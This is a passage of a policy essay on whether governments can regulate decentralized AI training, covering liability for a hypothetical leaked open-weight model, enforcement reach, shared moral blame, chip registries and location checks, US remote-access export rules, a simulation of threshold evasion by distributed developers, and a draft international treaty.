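Under the EU's definition, a provider must both develop a model and place it on the market. A coordinator who develops a model and then loses control of it may not have placed it on the market. A participant who leaks the model has published it but did not develop it alone, and might not be engaged in commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss this case. SB 53 has a similar gap because it requires the developer to report before deployment, and the leaker is probably not a developer.

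A company whose model leaks can also sue the uploader for breaking a confidentiality agreement or taking a trade secret. An open network makes both claims harder, because it may give full copies to strangers who have not signed any agreement. Copyright is also a doubtful basis for a suit, since courts have not settled whether anyone can own copyright in numbers that a program calculated.

### A leak from an open run

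Suppose a small American startup coordinates a permissionless training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two hundred participants in many countries contribute equally for 120 days, and every node holds a full copy of the model. The startup plans to test the finished model before deciding whether to release it. On the last day, a volunteer in Brazil posts the weights on a public website.

Each participant supplied half a percent of the computation, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than was used to train Covenant-72B. The run passed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold on day 10 and the 10²⁶ threshold in both SB 53 and the 2025 export rule on day 100. The last column of the table assumes that the United States has revived the 2025 rule and that it applies to participants' chips.

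| Party | EU AI Act | SB 53 | 2025 export rule, if revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Probably had to notify the Commission; unclear whether it is the provider of the leaked model | Frontier developer, but too small for penalties | Probably liable for helping foreign participants get controlled weights without licences |
| Validator | Probably no duties | Probably no duties | Possibly liable for approving the transfers |
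| American contributor | Probably no duties | Probably no duties | Probably liable for updates sent abroad after day 100 |
| Volunteer in Brazil | Probably not the provider | Not a frontier developer | Possibly liable for keeping the weights, but probably not for publishing them |

The startup could not easily rely on the exclusion for fundamental research, because it had not committed to publishing the results. Contributors might face more liability than they expect. At Covenant AI's pace, an American node would send about 1,400 updates in the last 20 days. The export statute allows a civil penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and adjustments for inflation have raised the $300,000 figure. If each update were a separate violation, the maximum would exceed $400 million per contributor. BIS would be very unlikely to seek that much, but the possibility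 might keep an American company out of the run.

The Commission could argue that the startup had already placed the model on the EU market by letting European participants download it. Its guidelines count copying a model onto a customer's own machines as placing it on the market, although participants are not quite customers. If a German company then built the leaked model into a product, the Commission would have a clearer case against that company. When a developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution, the guidelines treat a company that brings the model into the EU in a product as its provider.

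In this example, the law is harshest on the startup, which did not want the weights published yet, and on contributors who did nothing unusual. The volunteer who published the weights might face no charge for doing so. Without the export rule, the Americans would also face little legal risk from US authorities.

### Whom a government can reach

Proving that a party broke the law does little if the government can't collect a fine or make an arrest. The US government could easily reach the startup, which has staff, bank accounts and probably investors in the United States. BIS could also bar the company from dealing in goods subject to US export rules, which would cut it off from advanced chips.

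The volunteer would be much harder to reach. Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing citizens born there, and countries that do extradite their citizens usually require the act to be a crime in both places. An EU fine would be hard to collect from a person with no property in Europe. The volunteer might still face arrest on a trip to a country that cooperates with the United States, but only if prosecutors had a criminal charge to bring.

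The Tornado Cash cases show how much depends on where a developer lives. Storm lived in the United States and stood trial there. Alexey Pertsev lived in the Netherlands, where a court convicted him of money laundering, and he appealed. Roman Semenov, a Russian citizen, was still at large when US prosecutors announced charges in 2023, and his case was still open two years later, according to Willkie.

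Hiding behind a system does not always prevent a conviction, though. Roman Sterlingov denied running Bitcoin Fog, another mixing service, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

The fourth premise is therefore weak for a coordinator with a public name and offices in a country that controls weights. It is much stronger for a volunteer in a country without such controls, even one who uses a real name. A government can still discourage runs by punishing coordinators, but only as long as runs need coordinators within its reach.

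### Shared blame

Legal and moral responsibility can differ. An American contributor who sent an update abroad in good faith might owe a penalty but deserve little blame. The Brazilian volunteer would deserve a great deal of blame for posting a model after learning that it could help someone make a biological weapon, even if posting it broke no law.

Moral philosophers have long discussed the idea that blame shrinks when many people share an act. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

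In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed home. Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. On this view, adding more people to the group does not reduce each member's blame.

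One objection is that a person who makes no difference to the outcome has no reason to stay out of the group. This objection fits decentralized training well, because a network with spare participants can easily replace one who leaves. But contributors can't know in advance that their work will make no difference, and if they all reasoned this way, nothing would restrain the group.

Parfit and Kutz both chose cases with plainly terrible results. Contributors to an open model usually expect it to be useful, and most published models have not caused a disaster, so their blame for any harm depends on what they could reasonably have foreseen. A contributor who joins after the organizers promise to test the model has some excuse if the tests never take place. The organizers have much less excuse, because they chose the model's size and gave complete copies to strangers before anyone knew what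 it could do.

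## What governments can still act on

A government that can't charge the person who posted a model may still be able to prevent the training, or make the finished model harder to find and run. The claim's fifth premise, that governments have no such means, is false if taken literally, because a handful of companies make the chips that large training runs need, and governments already license chip sales. How much governments could achieve depends on who is training the model.

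An open volunteer network has to recruit strangers, so it advertises its run and often pays its members through public accounts. Officials can learn about the run from its website but may struggle to identify its members. A single owner who spreads chips over many small sites has no reason to advertise, so officials may not know there is anything to look for. If they do find one site, they have probably found the owner.

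### Chip sales, registries and location checks

The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, points out that US companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them, and that only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their smallest parts. Three companies dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need.

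Training over slow connections changes how developers link their chips, but they still need at least as many. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to stay relevant, even though they think decentralized training will make runs harder to detect and shut down. They suggest that regulators also look at the networking equipment inside each node and the speed of the chips' memory, which matter for large-scale training wherever the nodes are.

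Sales records are most useful for tracking chips that belong to a single large owner. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that a government could follow the big technology companies' chip purchases even if the chips were spread across many buildings. Cloud companies also record what each customer uses, and could share those records to expose a customer who splits one training run among several providers. Kryś and colleagues agree that this sharing would be necessary, but find that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly.

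Volunteers are harder to trace through chip sales because they can use chips they already own, but how much harder depends on the hardware. Covenant-72B's peers needed data-centre chips, so a supplier or cloud company probably has a record of them. Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop.

A chip registry would go further than sales records by requiring owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire a chip. Some proposals add a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and the chip returns an answer that only it could produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Singapore could not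 answer a server in Paris that quickly.

Location checks would reveal smuggled chips, or a large set of chips that one owner had placed at undeclared sites. They would reveal much less about volunteers, who own their chips lawfully and keep them where they declared them, because a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing.

These checks also depend on features that most existing chips lack. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the notes to a draft treaty, estimates that engineers would need two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable state, although weaker versions might be ready in months. Adding the features to existing chips might take another year or two if governments already knew where the chips were.

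### The US rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips have been able to rent time on chips in other countries. The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or with a parent headquartered there. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that provided this much before the rule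 have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule covers an owner with many sites by adding up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. It also applies to anyone who later changes how they use the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

It has much less effect on volunteers. An American startup that coordinates a run and publishes the model isn't obviously providing computing power to a Chinese company, even if a few contributors live in China. If a Chinese company coordinated the run, BIS could argue that the volunteers' machines were linked data centres working for it. That reading is untested, and a network the size of Covenant-72B's would reach only about half the threshold. The seller's knowledge would be another obstacle, because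 a shop that sells a server to a volunteer in Lyon rarely knows how it will be used.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying US-owned company. The Brazilian volunteer in the earlier example could not be extradited, but would now find it harder to buy advanced chips. The same rule formally removed the 2025 control on model weights from the regulations, so at the end of 2026 the United States no longer listed weights at all. A government that wanted to revive the control would have to write a new rule.

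Ordinary chip licensing now includes customer checks too. A January 2026 BIS rule requires companies applying to sell certain chips to China to show that the buyer will screen remote users, and to list any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. A laboratory must also test each shipment.

### Thresholds and small sites

Customer checks usually apply only above a certain size, to spare small customers the paperwork. SB 1047 and a proposed Commerce Department rule would have made data centres verify only customers with enough computing power to train a large model. Ball argues in a 2024 Hyperdimensional essay that developers could get around these checks, like other thresholds, by splitting up a training run.

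Ball was unsure that this would work in practice. Nobody knew then whether one training run could use data centres with different owners or different types of chips, or how many sites it could include. Developers have since trained INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B across data centres with different owners, and Google has combined two generations of its own chips in one run. It is still unclear how many sites a run can include.

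In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a well-funded developer trying to avoid regulation while a government actively searched for the training run. In the simulation, the developer could cross the computation thresholds in existing and proposed rules by spreading training over many small sites, but the cost rose steeply with scale.

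Rahman then rated six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
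| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Chip registries rate well because training over slow connections wastes computing power. A developer who spreads training across many sites needs more chips than one with a single data centre, so a registry that covers most chips is harder to avoid. The weakness is that chips already sold have no location checks and will remain useful for years.

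Whistleblower programmes rate well against private actors because a project spread over many sites needs many workers to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report the project. They also work with existing hardware. They are less effective against states because a government can't easily reach or protect people who work on another government's secret project.

Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating. Almost all internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees how much data moves and where, but not what it contains. The training methods that make these runs possible also send too little data to stand out. Rahman calls for more research but expects the problem to favour the people avoiding detection.

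The "high" rating for limits on internet speed assumes that a government could impose them, which Rahman doubts. The limits would have to apply to ordinary households and be far below their current speeds.

#### The memory threshold

Every rule so far has defined a large cluster by its computing speed. Rahman argues that memory matters as much, because it determines how large a model each site can hold. Rahman proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100 chips or more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount those 16 chips have.

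Developers who stayed under both limits would have to train a smaller model, which gains less from extra computation, or split a larger one between sites and lose quality when the sites compress the data they exchange. Rahman estimates that they would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a model at 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50% more. More sites would also require more staff and purchases, making it more likely that whistleblowers or inspectors would expose the training. Ordinary research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would stay well below both limits.

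#### How far to trust the simulation

Rahman based the simulation's estimates of lost efficiency on experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and up to 16 replicas, but the simulation's largest cases involve up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. For models split between sites, a more cautious assumption about compression would roughly halve the estimated useful computation. The formula that converts lost quality into lost computation could overestimate or underestimate the loss.

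Some of the simulation's assumptions favour the developer. It assumes the developer has enough good text to train on, has machines that never fall behind one another, and is willing to keep a run going for up to two years. A long run gives investigators more time, but Rahman finds that six months would still be enough to cross the thresholds. Other assumptions turned out to be too pessimistic. The simulation originally assumed updates could be compressed 16-fold, and Covenant-72B later achieved 146-fold compression with little loss.

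Crossing a threshold is also easier than building a strong model. Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as the current frontier, but the simulation's figures don't support this. After the adjustment for quality, its largest run is equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a twentieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Rahman thinks the adjustment is too harsh in milder cases, but a milder adjustment would not close the gap.

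### Informants, inspectors and payments

Rahman's ratings concern a secret operation with one owner, so they don't carry over directly to volunteer projects. A run with a public dashboard is already exposed, but an informant could sell the name behind an account, and many members of a project's chat group might know one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling, and Rahman proposes extending the idea to unauthorized training runs. Rewards paid from penalties would only be possible once a law forbids the run.

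Inspections have a long record in arms control. The last treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each country 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Inspections are especially useful when one owner runs all the sites, because records at one site can lead to the others. Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods continue when a few machines drop out. Inspecting volunteers would be slower. In most countries officials would need a warrant to enter a home, and each visit would lead to one machine, whose owner might know the other volunteers only by their online handles.

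Governments could have more influence over volunteers through money. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per node, renting the chips behind Covenant-72B for 80 days would have cost about $1.9 million. The people who supplied them were paid in coins, which could cover their bills only if someone bought them. A government could order the exchanges in its territory to stop trading a network's coin, or to report who sells it. Participants could still trade elsewhere, but probably at a lower price, and owners of expensive machines would have less reason to stay. This would not affect contributors who donate computing power, as INTELLECT-1's sponsors did.

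When the hardware has a single owner, the purchases are the evidence. Rahman compares them to bank deposits kept just small enough to avoid a report, a pattern money-laundering investigators already know how to find. Hardware for a very large run costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and few private organizations can spend that much unnoticed.

### The sites that host weights

After a model has been trained, a government can try to limit its distribution. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban on a dangerous model would work better than critics expect. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face and run large models on servers they rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. The article compares such a ban to gun control, which governments consider worthwhile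 even though some criminals still get guns.

The comparison is weaker for files than for guns, because people can keep copying a file, as they did with LLaMA. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A US ban would also face a First Amendment challenge.

Hosting companies have more influence over larger models. A model like Covenant-72B is easy to share by torrent. The unconfirmed "numbat" upload is about 50 times larger, would take about a week to download at 100 megabits per second, and would need a data centre's hardware to run. Even if a government could not remove such a file, it could ask cloud companies not to run the model.

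Whether removing a model from the main platforms is enough depends on the harm the government fears. Removal would sharply reduce casual use and keep the model out of most commercial products, but it would do little against a small, skilled group that needs only one copy.

Hosting companies can also delay a volunteer run, as Cloudflare could have done to Covenant-72B by closing its peers' accounts. Account closures would hardly affect a run with a single owner, who can use private servers.

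### A treaty that covers small clusters

One government acting alone can't inspect sites abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would let a coalition do so. Its terms are strict because the team, also from MIRI, believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction.

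| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Small experiments |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must approve | INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Pluralis-8B, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, Marin 535B, all frontier models |

Further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using open models that are already public, but think a coalition could prevent large improvements to them.

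The draft requires member states to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. States would have 120 days to find these clusters and would update a register of them every 90 days. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they were, as long as nobody networked them into a larger cluster, moved them between sites to defeat monitoring or used them for prohibited training.

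The draft would in practice make open volunteer runs illegal, even at sizes it allows. A Covenant-72B node has eight B200 chips, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s, so each node would already have to be in a declared facility. Individual owners of consumer cards would fall below the threshold, but they could not link enough cards to cross it. Inspectors must also be present at "the training facility" before they approve a run, and a volunteer network has no such place. The draft's notes say runs in this middle band need reports but not approval, which contradicts the article itself and would be somewhat easier on volunteers.

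Finding small clusters is the hard part. If Anyone Builds It's notes on a closely related draft describe data centres of 10,000 chips as fairly easy to locate, express uncertainty about 1,000, and predict real difficulty below 100. The limit was set at 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. A set of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit works well against an isolated cluster. It works less well against many clusters working together, a gap that Rahman's memory threshold is meant to narrow.

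Better training methods would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep up, a limit equivalent to 16 of today's chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two and less than 1 after three, when even a single chip would exceed it. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues call this ban unwelcome but necessary, and admit that there is not yet the political will for any of the draft's measures.

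### When other states decline

A state acting alone can license its chip exports, question its own coordinators, and give orders to the hosting companies and exchanges on its territory. The United States can influence chip supplies almost everywhere because most designs are American, but France or Singapore could regulate little beyond the machines, companies and people within its borders.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing stronger models, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to do so. They propose a council led by the two countries, each with a veto.

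For countries that stay out of the coalition, MIRI suggests rewards, such as access to the coalition's computing power, and pressure through chip embargoes and bans on imported AI services. Countries that came close to building superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of their hardware. MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents, but North Korea is a weak one because it built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. An embargo may work better on chips than on uranium, because chips wear out and become outdated, so a country without new supplies falls behind.

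That logic applies to frontier training, which needs many thousands of current chips. But a volunteer network in a country outside the agreement could continue training on older hardware and post its model on a local server accessible worldwide. An August 2026 essay in Just Security similarly argues that, for open models in general, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once innovation has spread through developer communities around the world.

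China and the United States have separately moved towards restricting open models. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Washington was preparing to blacklist some Chinese companies to protect American investment, and that Beijing was considering export limits like those it proposed in October. If both went ahead, fewer strong models would be free to download. That would make volunteer networks more useful and give governments more reason to stop them.

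### What the levers cost

Controls on weights restrict openness most directly. Another Just Security essay explains that a developer who must check every recipient can no longer offer the free download at the core of open access, and that such controls do little about misuse at home. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August defends open-weight models as a way for people to inspect, change and run the technology they depend on. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes policies that hold back American open-weight developers as the greatest single threat to the country's lead.

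Some of these advocates have commercial reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face among the letter's supporters, all of which gain when more people run open models. It also reports the argument that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", meaning that bans would mostly disarm people who want to defend themselves. This argument is strongest where a capable open model already exists, and weaker for an unreleased model, which people who would ignore a ban don't have either.

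Chip controls still let people download existing models, but they concentrate power. Large companies can afford to register their clusters and host inspectors. According to Ball, most universities have at best a few hundred chips for all their researchers, so many would exceed a 16-chip limit. Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide which medium-sized models anyone could train. Despite its openness, Marin would be illegal because of its size, unless the treaty's technical body made an exception.

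Kryś and colleagues see decentralized training as a possible check on this concentration, because people could own models collectively instead of relying on a few providers. It might also let hospitals or individuals contribute private data to a model without handing the data over. Ball fears that heavy controls would resemble the "War on Drugs", pushing development out of sight and leaving governments with less control than before. Ball would prefer that governments build the institutions to cope with widely available AI.

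Governments have to weigh these costs against the danger the networks pose. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences keep up. Models trained by volunteer networks are currently well behind the frontier, so these networks alone are a weak reason for a chip registry or a ban on hosting. The possibility of a secret developer with hundreds of millions of dollars is a better reason for a registry, and the measures that work best against such a developer would burden hobbyists least.
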